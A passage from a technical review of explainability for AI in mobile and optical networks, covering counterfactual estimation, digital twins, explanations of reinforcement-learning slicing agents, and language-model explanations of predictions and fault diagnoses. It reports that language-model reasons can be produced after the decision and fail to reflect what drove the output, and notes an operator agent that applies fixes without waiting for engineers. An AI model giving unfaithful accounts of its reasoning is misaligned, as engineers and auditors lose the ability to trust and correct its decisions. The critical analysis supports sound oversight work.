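An engineer may care less about the model's output than about what the network would have done under a different decision. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating this from an operator's logs. The main experiment uses an uplink emulator from Nokia in which a controller chooses between two scheduling apps, one that serves users in turn and one that takes account of channel quality. After the channel-aware app has run, the method estimates how much data would have been left in each user's queue if the controller had chosen the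 turn-based app.

The logs are a biased guide, because the controller ran the take-turns app mainly when conditions suited it. Hou and colleagues correct for this by weighting each logged case according to the chance of each choice:

weight ∝ (chance of the app that ran tonight) / (chance of the app in question)

A case where those chances were 80 and 20 percent gets four times the weight of one where they were equal. The method trains a model on 3,000 cases to predict a range for each queue. It then uses 50 further cases, with these weights, to adjust the ranges until they should contain the true values for all users at least 80 percent of the time.

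The method met the 80 percent target in every setting tested. Without the weights, it missed the target unless the controller's choice was close to random. The full method also met the target with 8, 16 and 32 users, but the ranges became wider with more users, and even a reliable range can be too wide to show which app was better.

The guarantee assumes that the logs record everything that influenced the choice of app, and that the operator knows how likely each app was to be chosen. If a controller always makes the same choice in a given situation, the logs contain no evidence about the alternative. The method also compares whole apps, so an engineer couldn't use it to find out whether 15 more blocks would have been enough.

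### Trying the change in a digital twin

A network digital twin is a virtual copy of a network, kept up to date with data from the real one. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), it can be used to predict what is likely to happen if the network carries out an action. For the slice, the software would move 15 blocks in the twin, replay tonight's traffic and report the delay on both slices. The engineer would see the damage to the second slice before it affected any customers.

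An engineer could simulate a counterfactual in a digital twin of the network, although an application would first have to translate it into network settings. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 4G and 5G standards, has included digital twins in its specifications for managing 5G networks. An authorised application requests a scenario, and the twin service loads current network data, runs the simulation and returns a report. The uses that 3GPP studied include checking energy-saving policies and trying out high-risk configuration changes.

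Working network digital twins are still small. *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network* (Costa, Zhou and Granelli, 2025) reports that a laboratory twin of a private 5G network reproduced the network's behaviour with high accuracy, but notes that very few real implementations exist. *Network Digital Twin for Route Optimization in 5G/B5G Transport Slicing* (2025) uses a twin to predict how alternative routes would perform, and reports accurate predictions on networks of 8, 16 and 30 nodes.

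That second twin is itself a neural network, so testing a counterfactual on it means checking one model's prediction with another model. If both were trained on the same logs, they may make the same errors. A twin with no data on the congested link would predict that the 15 blocks would work, just as the violation model did. Before relying on a twin, an operator could apply some of the changes that passed its test to a few cells for a limited time and compare the predicted delay with the measured delay.

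## How can a resource-allocation agent be explained?

An attribution or a counterfactual explains one output of a model. The slicing agent Fiandrino and colleagues studied makes a decision about every 250 milliseconds, or about 14,400 an hour, and each decision changes the network state the agent acts on next. A performance team that wants to know why a KPI has drifted needs an explanation of the whole sequence of decisions.

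### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a prediction

The agent receives the KPIs only as the autoencoder's nine compressed numbers, each of which may mix several KPIs. If an attribution method gives the fourth number a high score, an engineer cannot tell from that score which KPIs influenced the agent's decision.

The agent's past actions also make its decisions harder to explain. Suppose the low-delay slice has a full buffer and the agent gives it more resource blocks. The full buffer looks like the cause of this action, but it may have filled because the agent gave the slice too few blocks a second earlier.

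The agent also changes several settings at once. There are 1,176 ways to divide 50 blocks among the three slices if each gets at least one, and 27 combinations of scheduling rules, which makes 31,752 possible actions. When the bitrate rises after the agent has changed both the blocks and the rules, either change could have caused it.

Some effects of an allocation decision are delayed. Taking blocks from the low-delay slice can raise the broadband bitrate immediately, while the low-delay buffer fills over the following steps. An explanation based only on the next measurement would include the bitrate gain but miss most of the buffer growth.

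### Standard tools on the slicing agent

Fiandrino and colleagues first tried SHAP on the agent, but SHAP could score only the nine compressed numbers, not the original KPIs. At one point, all the scores were low just as the agent switched to a different scheduling rule, so they did little to explain the kind of change an engineer would most want to understand.

SHAP was also slow, taking hours on powerful graphics cards (Nvidia's RTX 3090 and A100) and 26 hours for experiments with four or more users. Each experiment lasted 30 minutes, or about 7,200 decisions. If SHAP covered all of them, one explanation took about 13 seconds, far longer than an xApp's one-second limit. Nine inputs have only 512 possible subsets, so a smaller background sample or a trained approximation such as fastSHAP might be much faster, though neither would make the nine numbers meaningful to an engineer.

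The team then trained a tree-based XGBoost model to predict the agent's action from the same nine numbers. Across six set-ups, it matched the agent in 18.74 to 58.52 percent of cases. The measure is strict, since a prediction of 35 blocks counts as wrong if the agent chose 36. Even so, the model predicted a different action in at least four out of ten cases, which makes this surrogate a poor guide to why the agent acted.

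### A graph of actions and their effects

EXPLORA works around the autoencoder by recording the KPIs measured after each action. The system receives these KPIs as input before its next action, so the record shows both the effects of one action and the inputs to the next.

The software stores this record as a graph. Each node is an action, meaning one division of the blocks and one set of scheduling rules. The node also holds the values of every KPI, for every slice, that followed the action. An arrow from one node to another means the agent took the second action directly after the first. In an example from the paper, the agent keeps 36 blocks for the broadband slice, 3 for the sensor slice and 11 for the low-delay slice, and changes only the scheduling rules.

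| Step | Scheduling rules (broadband, sensor, low-delay) | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waterfilling, proportional fair, proportional fair | New node |
| 1 | Proportional fair, round robin, waterfilling | New node and an arrow to it |
| 2 | Waterfilling, proportional fair, proportional fair | Arrow back to the first node, which gains new KPI values |

The broadband bitrate rose between the last two steps. The division of blocks stayed the same, so it can't explain the rise. The remaining possible causes are the scheduling rules or a change in traffic or radio conditions.

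EXPLORA then sorts every transition into one of four classes by which settings changed, and calculates how each KPI changed during the transition. The table shows the typical pattern for the agents that favour the broadband slice and for those that favour the low-delay slice.

| Settings that changed | Broadband agent | Low-delay agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rules only | Bitrate steady, small changes in other KPIs | Bitrate slightly lower, more packets sent |
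| Blocks only | Lower bitrate, fewer packets sent | Smaller buffer, usually fewer packets sent |
| Both | Large changes in buffer size | Mainly more packets sent |
| Neither | No change | No change |

The agents changed both kinds of setting in about half of all transitions and repeated the previous action in about 5 percent.

The last step is to train a small decision tree to predict the class of transition from the KPI changes that accompanied it. An engineer can follow the tree's branches to a statement such as "when the bitrate fell, the agent had usually changed only the blocks." The tree summarises the graph and is not meant to imitate the agent, a task on which trees had already performed badly.

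EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average to build the graph and the summary, about 40,000 times faster than SHAP. However, SHAP scores the inputs to individual decisions, while EXPLORA describes a pattern across thousands of them. That pattern is useful to a performance team investigating a drifting KPI, but not to an engineer who needs to know why the agent chose 36 blocks at a particular moment.

Fiandrino and colleagues claim more than the graph supports when they say the agent uses a class of transition "to" achieve an effect. They report with surprise that the broadband agent changes only the blocks to reduce throughput, although its reward favours throughput. A simpler possibility is that demand fell and the agent moved the blocks elsewhere. The graph shows that the two events occurred together, but not which caused the other. They accept a similar point for some odd results from the low-delay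 agent, which they attribute to random variation in traffic.

### Replacing and blocking the agent's actions

EXPLORA can also change what the agent does. It runs as a separate xApp on the near-real-time RIC, which sends it each action before passing it to the base station. EXPLORA estimates the action's reward from the KPIs stored in the graph and applies a fixed rule. In one version, it replaces action a with action a* if both of these conditions hold:

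expected reward of a < average reward over the last 10 or 20 steps

expected reward of a* > expected reward of a

The software chooses a* from the actions that have followed the agent's previous action in the past, picking the one with the highest expected reward. A second version looks for a higher bitrate instead.

Fiandrino and colleagues tested the rules on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radios through simulated radio conditions, in a scenario based on base-station locations in Rome. They report that replacing actions raised the bitrate by 4 percent at the median and by 10 percent in the tail of the distribution. The tests had one to six users, so they provide little evidence about busy cells.

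An automatic rule made all of these replacements using only the KPI averages in the graph. The experiment shows that those averages contain information the agent had failed to exploit. The gain is not evidence that explanations help engineers, because no engineer read an explanation and decided to overrule the agent. It isn't evidence for the decision tree either, because the rule didn't use it.

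A third version of the rule is designed to pick actions with a lower expected reward for the low-delay agent, and it shortened the longest buffers considerably. This is odd because a full buffer is supposed to lower this agent's reward. Perhaps the low-reward actions restricted the broadband slice. If so, the reward was a poor measure of what the operator wanted, which would be useful for a developer to know.

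The paper reports that the rules changed the agent's actions at an average rate of 63 percent when they used the previous 10 steps and 59 percent when they used the previous 20. If these are shares of all decisions, the rules had more influence than the agent on what the network did, and an explanation of the agent alone would mislead an auditor. The log would need to record both the action the agent proposed and the one that took effect.

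Shielding is a stricter alternative in which software blocks specified actions. For example, an operator might require the low-delay slice to always keep at least five blocks. Lu and colleagues describe shields that check each action against a formally stated rule, and related schemes that hand control to a verified backup controller when the agent leaves a safe region. An engineer can see from the rule why the shield blocked an action, but not why the agent proposed it. Fiandrino and colleagues preferred replacement because it leaves every action available. Their software rarely replaced the same action more than three times. But replacement offers no guarantee, since an action that worked well on average can still fail on a given occasion.

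### Decision trees and symbolic descriptions

Metis, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns a trained agent into decision trees. For other kinds of network decision, it uses hypergraphs, which can link more than two items at once. According to Fiandrino and colleagues, Metis worked well on Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video from readable measurements, such as recent throughput and how much video is waiting to play. The slicing agent is harder to explain with a tree because an autoencoder makes its inputs unreadable and it has to choose several settings, where Pensieve chooses one. When Fiandrino and colleagues tried decision trees on agents with several settings, the trees grew too large and generalised poorly after pruning. Trustee, another tool that builds a tree from a model, would also have to work with the autoencoder's unreadable output.

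*SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, including Fiandrino, 2025) also uses a graph but replaces the numbers with short logical statements. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. The software translates each state and action into these statements, counts how often they occur together, and draws a graph of the transitions between them.

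Applying the method to the same slicing agents showed that the broadband agent kept its slice's blocks in one category, C4, 93 percent of the time and adapted mainly by changing the scheduling rule. The low-delay agent varied its choices more but was only slightly better at keeping the low-delay buffer short. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the reward weights is not enough to tune the agent. A developer could act on that finding, which would have been hard to see in a list of SHAP values.

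To understand a statement such as "the slice stays in C4", an engineer needs to know what C4 means, and the paper defines its categories inconsistently. The text divides the 50 blocks into ten equal categories, which would make C4 a share of 15 to 20 blocks. The table lists only five categories, and if those are equal, C4 would be 30 to 40 blocks.

Duttagupta and colleagues also report that their graph has at most 180 nodes for the slicing agent, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA. Much of that reduction comes from describing each slice separately, with 60 possible statements per slice. Describing all three slices together would take 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 combinations. The smaller graph is easier to read, but it can't show that the agent takes blocks from one slice to give them to another.

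The second test used a base station with many antennas that can serve several users at once. At each step, an agent chooses which of seven users to serve, using measurements of real indoor radio channels. The software searches for similar past states and substitutes the action that earned the most reward. This raised the total reward by a median of 11.76 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for Metis.

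SymbXRL's own developers made the comparison, and it measures reward rather than the quality of the explanations. If a tree is meant to imitate an agent, it would even count as a success for the tree to earn almost the same reward as the agent. Duttagupta and colleagues judged the clarity of their explanations themselves and did not test them with engineers.

In an experiment closer to what an engineer might do, the researchers wrote a logical rule that banned the agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. When the software deleted user 6 from each action, the reward fell quickly. When it instead chose a past action that left out user 6 and had worked well in a similar state, the reward rose above the original agent's, although the total reward doesn't show that user 6 received no service during the ban. Engineers can therefore use the same notation to read explanations of the agent's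 behavior and to give it instructions.

### Self-explaining agents

A different approach is to build the explanation into the agent, so that no post hoc method is necessary. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, do this at Ericsson Research. Their agent scores each possible action with a formula that looks like a linear model:

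score = θ₁(x) × x₁ + θ₂(x) × x₂ + … + θ_d(x) × x_d + b

The x values are the inputs, and b is a constant for each action. A neural network calculates new weights θ for every set of inputs, so the agent can learn complex behaviour. Each product θᵢ(x) × xᵢ is input i's contribution, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. Training penalises weights that change sharply between similar sets of inputs.

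The team tested the agent in mobile-env, a simulator, with three phones and three base stations. For each phone, the agent receives 13 values, including signal quality and the load on each station, and decides whether to connect to a station or disconnect from it. Over 15 runs, the version without the constant b averaged a return of 1.805, and the version with it averaged 1.780. An ordinary neural network averaged 1.803, and the best fixed rule averaged 1.428. The differences between the learned agents were far smaller than the variation between runs, so the built-in explanation had little effect on performance on this small problem. A stronger penalty lowered the return.

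The contributions are exact but can still mislead. Suppose the weight on signal quality equals the station's load, and the weight on load is zero. The score is then load × signal quality, so both inputs matter equally. The explanation would attribute the whole score to signal quality and none to load, because load affects the score only through the weight. The training penalty limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that the neural network that produces the weights remains opaque.

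They also combined the contributions from many decisions into global explanations. For each input, they took its contribution to the chosen action, subtracted its largest contribution to any other action, and grouped decisions with similar results. The resulting scores correlated strongly with those from two gradient-based methods, DeepLift and Input × Gradient, but at best weakly with those from GradientSHAP, an approximation of SHAP.

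Part of that agreement follows from the formula. With a single input, the slope of θ(x) × x is θ(x) plus x times the slope of θ. The penalty keeps the slope of θ small, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives roughly θ(x) × x, which is the contribution. Agreement with GradientSHAP would have been more informative.

The method also needs inputs that an engineer can read, so it would not help with the slicing agent unless the designers removed the autoencoder. It explains one step at a time, which Nowosadko and colleagues say may miss aspects of a long-term strategy.

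### Explaining an action by its expected outcome

CrystalBox and temporal policy decomposition explain an agent's long-term strategy in terms of expected future outcomes. When an engineer asks about an action, these methods forecast what will follow from it.

The forecast is useful because the agent's total reward is a sum, so software can split it by component or by time step. Suppose the agent can either move five blocks to the broadband slice or keep the current division. The figures below are invented, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

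| Action and part of the reward | Now | Next step | Step after | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move blocks: broadband bitrate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.71 |
| Move blocks: low-delay buffer | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.26 |
| Leave as is: broadband bitrate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.355 |
| Leave as is: low-delay buffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the blocks has a total of 2.71 − 1.26 = 1.45, slightly more than 1.355, so an agent that maximises the total would move them. Unlike an attribution over the current KPIs, the table shows an engineer that the choice is close, that it favours broadband customers but harms the low-delay slice, and that the harm is still growing at the third step.

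The engineer can also check such a forecast. If the low-delay buffer fills faster than expected, either the forecast or the agent's picture of the network is wrong. But the forecast figures are estimates, usually from another trained model, and they assume that the agent will keep following the same policy. A sudden rise in traffic could make them useless. A forecast also doesn't show which measurements led the agent to its choice, so a developer looking for a faulty counter would still need attribution.

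### Where the field stood in August 2026

Lu and colleagues, who surveyed reinforcement learning for radio networks in August 2026, sort the work on explanation into three groups. The first explains the actions of a trained agent, as EXPLORA does. The second uses explanations to guide training. The third makes the policy itself easier to read. DeRAN, a recent example of the third group, converts network measurements into meaningful features and expresses the control policy as symbolic rules. The survey places slow explanations in the non-real-time RIC, where they can support audits and debugging.

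Lu and colleagues know of no widely adopted benchmark for these agents. Each paper tends to define its own version of a task such as slicing, with its own traffic, reward and settings. EXPLORA's 4 percent gain is in one agent's bitrate and SymbXRL's 12 percent gain is in another agent's reward, so we can't use these figures to rank the two methods. Neither figure measures whether the explanations are correct.

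Tests on real equipment are also limited. Rezazadeh and colleagues ran their resource-block agent on commercial 5G test hardware with emulated phones, and its allocations matched demand with more than 90 percent accuracy. The importance scores for the links between network states all started at 1, and after training only one was above zero. The resulting explanation is very short, but an engineer can't tell from a link between two states which KPI mattered.

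In an operator's network, unlike in experiments with a single agent, several xApps may act on the same base station. A graph like EXPLORA's would then attribute to one agent KPI changes that another had caused. The survey cites work that combines Shapley values with causal estimates to determine which xApp was responsible for a drop in a KPI. Lu and colleagues also call for monitoring that compares predicted with observed outcomes and returns control to a fallback when safety requirements are no longer met. Such monitoring could catch a failing agent before anyone had explained its behaviour.

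## Do explanations written by language models add anything?

SHAP charts and action graphs take training to read, and many engineers on shift won't have had it. A language model can turn the same output into ordinary sentences. This helps only if the sentences match the output and the output is correct.

### From scores to sentences

One well-documented example comes from optical networks, which carry traffic over long distances as light in fibre. Before an operator sets up a lightpath (a route through the fibre at one wavelength), it wants to predict the bit error rate, the share of bits that will arrive wrong. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Kiarash Rezaei and colleagues predict this rate using an XGBoost model with 12 inputs, including the number of fibre spans on the route and the modulation order, the number of different signals the transmitter can send.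 SHAP then scores each input and the joint effect of each pair of inputs. A language model uses the prediction and scores to write an explanation for the engineer's dashboard.

| Step | Possible error | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The lightpath performs better or worse than predicted | Measure the lightpath in use |
| SHAP scores | The scores credit the wrong inputs | Run deletion tests, or test SHAP on a model with known workings |
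| Description | The text misstates the scores or omits the important ones | Compare the text with the scores |
| Advice | The suggested change would not have the promised effect | Rerun the model with the change, then try it in the network |

The finished text reads just as smoothly no matter which step went wrong. The model's average prediction error was 0.0001, which the paper describes as high accuracy. But the model predicted an error rate of 0.00045 for one published lightpath, so an average prediction error would be more than a fifth of that value.

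For that lightpath, the number of spans had a SHAP value of −0.0033, and one of the generated texts wrongly stated that adding spans would therefore reduce errors. The value shows only that this lightpath's number of spans, apparently six, lowered the prediction. In another of the paper's examples, 13 spans raised the prediction by 0.0059, which suggests that fewer spans are better and that an engineer who followed the text would look for a worse route.

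A second text, generated with a different prompt, had the direction right and recommended lowering the modulation order from 64 to closer to 16. SHAP doesn't test such changes, so someone would have to rerun the model to see whether the predicted error rate falls enough. Lowering the order to 16 would also cut the number of bits in each signal from six to four, which would reduce the lightpath's capacity by a third at the same signalling rate.

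### How two researchers rated the texts

The team picked 40 predictions at random and had a language model explain each one twice, once from a plain prompt and once from a structured prompt. The model was DeepSeek-R1 with 32.8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per parameter so that it could run on local hardware. The plain prompt contained the SHAP values of single inputs. The structured prompt added the scores for pairs of inputs, rules for reading positive and negative values, and a fixed format for the answer. Two senior researchers with long experience of explainable AI in optical networks rated the texts independently, without knowing which prompt had produced each text.

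| Measure | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the text matches the SHAP output | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Scope: the text emphasises the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

"Correct" here means true to the SHAP output, not to the network.

Each of the 40 texts received two ratings, so the correctness scores correspond to 77 and 78 out of 80, a difference of one rating. The scope scores differ by about five ratings. The paper reports a 12.2 percent gain in usefulness, which is the 0.61-point rise as a share of the five-point scale. Relative to the plain prompt's score, the gain is 16 percent.

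The raters agreed on correctness for 93 percent of the plain-prompt texts and 95 percent of the others, which means they disagreed on three plain-prompt texts and two of the others. These five disagreements account for every "incorrect" rating, so the raters never both rejected the same text. If the text that misread the spans was among the 40, at least one rater accepted it.

The study can't show that the pair scores caused the improvement, because the structured prompt also explained how to read the values. One rule in the prompt could also do harm. When an input's effect contradicts what engineers would expect, the rule tells the language model to consult the pair scores and revise its conclusion. The pair scores sometimes explain the surprising effect, but the effect can also mean that the prediction model has learned something false. In that case, the revised text would explain away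 evidence of the error.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which reached only 65 percent correctness even after reviewing its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached 96.3 percent with a plain prompt, so most of the improvement probably came from the newer language model.

The study shows that one prompt produced better text than another, but it doesn't show whether text is better than a SHAP chart alone, because neither rater compared the two. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* recommends also measuring how much generated text changes investigation time, which would test usefulness more directly.

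*Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven language models. Four experts rated 40 texts from DeepSeek-R1, and the team then chose the automated judge whose ratings came closest to the experts'. This judge, a language model called Prometheus, scored 100 texts from each of the seven models. Most models scored close to the maximum on correctness and scope, and only their usefulness scores differed clearly. Gemma3, with 12 billion parameters, offered the best balance of quality and size.

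The high correctness scores are weak evidence. If the experts accepted nearly all of the 40 texts, as in the first study, a judge that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them almost perfectly. Planting known errors in the texts, such as reversed signs, would show whether the judge can detect them.

### Keeping the evidence with the text

An engineer or auditor who doubts a generated explanation needs the data behind it. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability*, propose a framework called Capture–Characterize–Communicate:

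1. Capture: the system logs the model's inputs, its output and the context, such as network load and the candidate paths.
2. Characterize: SHAP or another local method works out which inputs drove the decision.
3. Communicate: the system produces an explanation card with a short reason, the main factors and a recommended check.

Each card links back to the log and the scores, so an auditor could trace an error to the prediction, the attribution or the text. The recommended check also gives the engineer something to do besides accept the output.

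The paper illustrates the framework with the optical study and with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses routes in a simulator. The team trained a surrogate model to copy the agent's choices and applied SHAP to the surrogate. This adds another possible source of error, since the surrogate may choose differently from the agent, as Fiandrino and colleagues found with their slicing agents.

Rezaei and colleagues also claim that non-specialist staff can act on a two-sentence reason without looking at SHAP plots, and that people find the texts more useful than the plots. The optical study supports neither claim, because its raters were specialists and compared only texts.

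### When the language model gives the advice

In the optical pipeline, the language model describes another model's decision, and anyone can compare its text with the SHAP values. Operators are also introducing assistants in which the language model makes the recommendation itself, so there may be no separate scores to compare with its explanation.

In March 2026 the German operator O2 Telefónica (2026) announced the Network Operations Agent (NOA), an assistant it had developed itself. Engineers ask NOA questions, and it analyses network data, suggests diagnostic steps and points out solutions that worked in similar cases. The company's technology chief compares it to "an all-knowing colleague". O2 Telefónica also uses NOA to train new staff and expects it to increase the share of trouble tickets that need no manual work.

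The announcement gives no figures for how often NOA's advice and the reasons for it are correct. This matters most for new staff, who are least likely to notice a wrong reason. References to earlier cases are easier to verify, because an engineer can open the old ticket. The ticket would show that a similar case existed, but not that NOA based its advice on it.

O2 Telefónica describes NOA as leaving the decision to the engineer. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, built on Google's Gemini models, can act on its own, and in its first month it triggered more than 100 fixes at Christmas markets without waiting for an engineer. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation after such a fix can only review or reverse it. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026), the language model presents an explanation and a proposed action, but can't change settings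 itself and must wait for approval. The engineer may have little besides the explanation to go on, so a convincing but wrong one could lead them to approve an action they should have rejected.

### Why a stated reason is not a record

A language model chooses each piece of text based on the text before it. If it recommends restarting a base station and an engineer then asks why, the recommendation is already part of that text, and the model continues with reasons that fit it. If it had recommended adjusting an antenna instead, it might have given equally fitting reasons for that. *CRAFT* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) points out that a reason produced after the decision is not guaranteed to have driven the output.

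Asking for the reasons first is better but doesn't settle the matter. The model then works in two stages:

P(reasons, answer | data) = P(reasons | data) × P(answer | data, reasons)

The last term depends on the data as well as the reasons, so the model can base its answer on the data alone and ignore the reasons it has just written. A researcher can test for this by keeping the data fixed, changing the reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

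Gajjar and Shah train small language models to reason before answering. A larger model receives network KPIs together with the right answer and writes reasons for that answer. A second copy of the larger model receives the KPIs and the reasons but not the answer. The software keeps the example only if the second copy answers correctly. The small models then learn from the remaining examples.

Training one small model to reason before answering improved its accuracy on a task with four types of traffic. It identified 81 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent when trained to give only the answer. Without training on reasons, it produced no valid answers when asked to reason.

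The filter doesn't establish that the selected reasons are "causally informative", as Gajjar and Shah describe them. The second copy also receives the KPIs and might have found the answer without the reasons. The reasons may also simply state the answer, since the model that wrote them had it. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) partly deals with the second problem by cutting off each text before its conclusion and checking whether another model can still reach the right answer. Both filters test the training examples, and Gajjar and Shah report no test of whether changing a trained model's reasons changes its answer.

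*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports such a test from outside telecom. On 400 choices between actions in a simulated household, a trained model was right 86.5 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasons and 80.75 percent when it didn't, so most of its correct choices didn't depend on writing them. The researchers also inserted plausible reasons for the wrong action. The trained model followed them in 28.25 percent of cases, compared with 81.75 percent for the original model. Training can therefore greatly change how much the reasons matter. A model that always follows its written reasons is easier to explain, but it will also follow any mistakes in them.

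The closest telecom test is *TeleResilienceBench* (2026), which gives models the first half of a flawed line of reasoning and asks them to continue. Gajjar and Shah report that even the strongest models recovered less than a third of the time, which suggests that the written reasoning influences the answer. But another model had already got the questions wrong, so some of the failures may reflect hard questions instead.

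### Evidence from fault diagnosis

Researchers who study telecom fault diagnosis have mostly tested whether a model's diagnosis is right and whether the evidence supports it. Both tests can expose a bad explanation, but they don't show what produced the diagnosis.

*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025) introduces TeleLogs, a set of synthetic faults, and reports over 95 percent accuracy for its best model. It presents such models as potentially "explainable diagnostic tools". Shuffling the order of the tables and the labels of the possible causes reduced accuracy more for the smaller models, although it stayed above 75 percent. Those models had evidently relied partly on cues unrelated to the network. An explanation that mentioned only vehicle speed and handovers would omit those cues.

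In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues at Samsung (2026) trained a small model to go through four checks before naming a cause. It reached 94 percent accuracy on TeleLogs and 65 percent on a second dataset. In a published example, a car's download speed has dropped and there are seven possible causes. The checks rule out high vehicle speed, too few resource blocks, frequent handovers and excessive distance from the cell. The explanation then gives the antenna's tilt as the cause. It doesn't mention the other two possibilities, interference between cells with clashing identifiers and a better neighbouring cell, although the input contained data on both.

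The gap probably comes from the training. Software wrote the example explanations from templates, using the known right answer, so the model learned to end with a confident reason even when the checks had not singled out one cause. Its explanations would probably sound just as confident in the 35 percent of cases it got wrong on the second dataset.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents did before they answered. The agents could run diagnostic commands, which returned outputs recorded from real network equipment. The best of four agents fully diagnosed 60 of 126 problems (48 percent), compared with 81 percent for human experts. In 47 of those 60, it skipped at least one check in the experts' reference solution. Some of the skipped checks may have been unnecessary, because the benchmark recognises only one route to each answer. Still, a correct diagnosis does not prove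 that the agent gathered the evidence an engineer would want before acting on it.

Other benchmarks evaluate the explanation itself. *Toward Realistic Wi-Fi Fault Diagnosis* (2026) compares the evidence a language model cites with the actual state of the network. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether an agent's conclusions follow from what it found. An agent could do well on both even if it didn't reach its diagnosis in the way its explanation describes.

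An operator can make a simpler comparison by checking the explanation against a log of the agent's commands. If the explanation describes a check on a neighbouring cell but the log contains no such command, the engineer has good reason to distrust the explanation. *Context Graph* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks with several agents, linking their recorded decisions, policies and measurements. It treats a link as causal only when a counterfactual analysis supports it. The record still can't show what happened inside each language model, but engineers can check the entries against the network's own data.

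## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Engineers can catch only some wrong outputs by comparing an explanation with a command log, and they have to judge the rest from the explanation itself. Studies can test whether explanations improve that judgement by measuring how often people overrule wrong outputs and how often they overrule right ones.

### Two rates and 1,000 alarms

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms and 100 of them are false. The table uses invented figures to compare engineers who see only the alarms with engineers who also see explanations.

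| | Alarms only | Alarms with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms that engineers dismiss | 40% | 60% |
| Share of real alarms that engineers dismiss | 2% | 5% |
| False alarms dismissed, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Real alarms dismissed, out of 900 | 18 | 45 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 922 | 915 |

With explanations, the engineers catch 20 more false alarms but also dismiss 27 more real ones, so they make 7 fewer correct decisions and their accuracy falls from 92.2 to 91.5 percent. The explanations would look successful if a study reported only the share of false alarms caught. A study that reported only accuracy would probably find no effect, although the engineers' behaviour had changed a good deal.

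Whether the change is worth having depends on what each mistake costs:

benefit = 20 × (cost of accepting a wrong output) − 27 × (cost of rejecting a right one)

The explanations are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does at least 1.35 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is unlikely for alarms, because accepting a false alarm wastes an investigation, while dismissing a real one leaves a fault in the network. Explanations with the same two rates could be worthwhile for configuration changes, because accepting a wrong change may cause an outage, while rejecting a good one usually just delays an improvement.

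The result also depends on how many outputs are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 alarms were false, the same rates would mean 2 more false alarms caught and about 30 more real ones dismissed. Security teams, however, often face mostly false alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a measurement from one large organisation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst who dismissed 10,000 such alerts without reading them would be correct on about 9,999 of them but would miss the real attack.

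The first rate minus the second measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones. The difference is zero for someone who overrules at random, and in the example it rises from 38 to 55 percentage points. An explanation that only makes people more or less suspicious tends to raise or lower both rates together. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, keeps both rates low. An engineer who accepts all 1,000 alarms is right about 900 of them but misses all 100 false ones.

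Neither rate covers the faults that a detector misses. A missed fault raises no alarm, so the engineer has no explanation to read.

### Ratings from network engineers

A single query of a preprint archive for user studies with network operators or NOC engineers returned no controlled experiment that measured either rate. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, for example in a vendor's unpublished tests.

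Telecom researchers often say their explanations are meant to improve decisions. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* argues that readable text lets engineers validate or override a decision. Fiandrino and colleagues expect operators to use EXPLORA to "consciously override or inhibit AI decisions", but an automatic rule did all the overriding in their tests.

The closest human evidence from telecom is ratings, such as those experts gave to explanatory texts in the optical-network study by Rezaei and colleagues. The experts did not have to accept or reject a lightpath, so their ratings can't show whether the texts would have helped them notice a bad prediction.

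In log analysis, experts have rated a tool's explanations highly even though it detected anomalies poorly. The survey of security alert screening describes LogPrompt, which uses a language model to interpret log files. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. On the separate task of detecting anomalies as logs arrived, its F1 score was 0.45 at best. An engineer who judged LogPrompt by its explanations would have expected it to detect anomalies much better than it did.

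User studies of any kind are rare. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) reviewed 75 studies of explainable machine learning in computer security, selected from more than 300 papers they read. Their paper is also titled *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", but is unrelated to the study of network control loops. The explanations were meant to help a model's users in 58 percent of the studies, but only 14 percent of cases included a user study.

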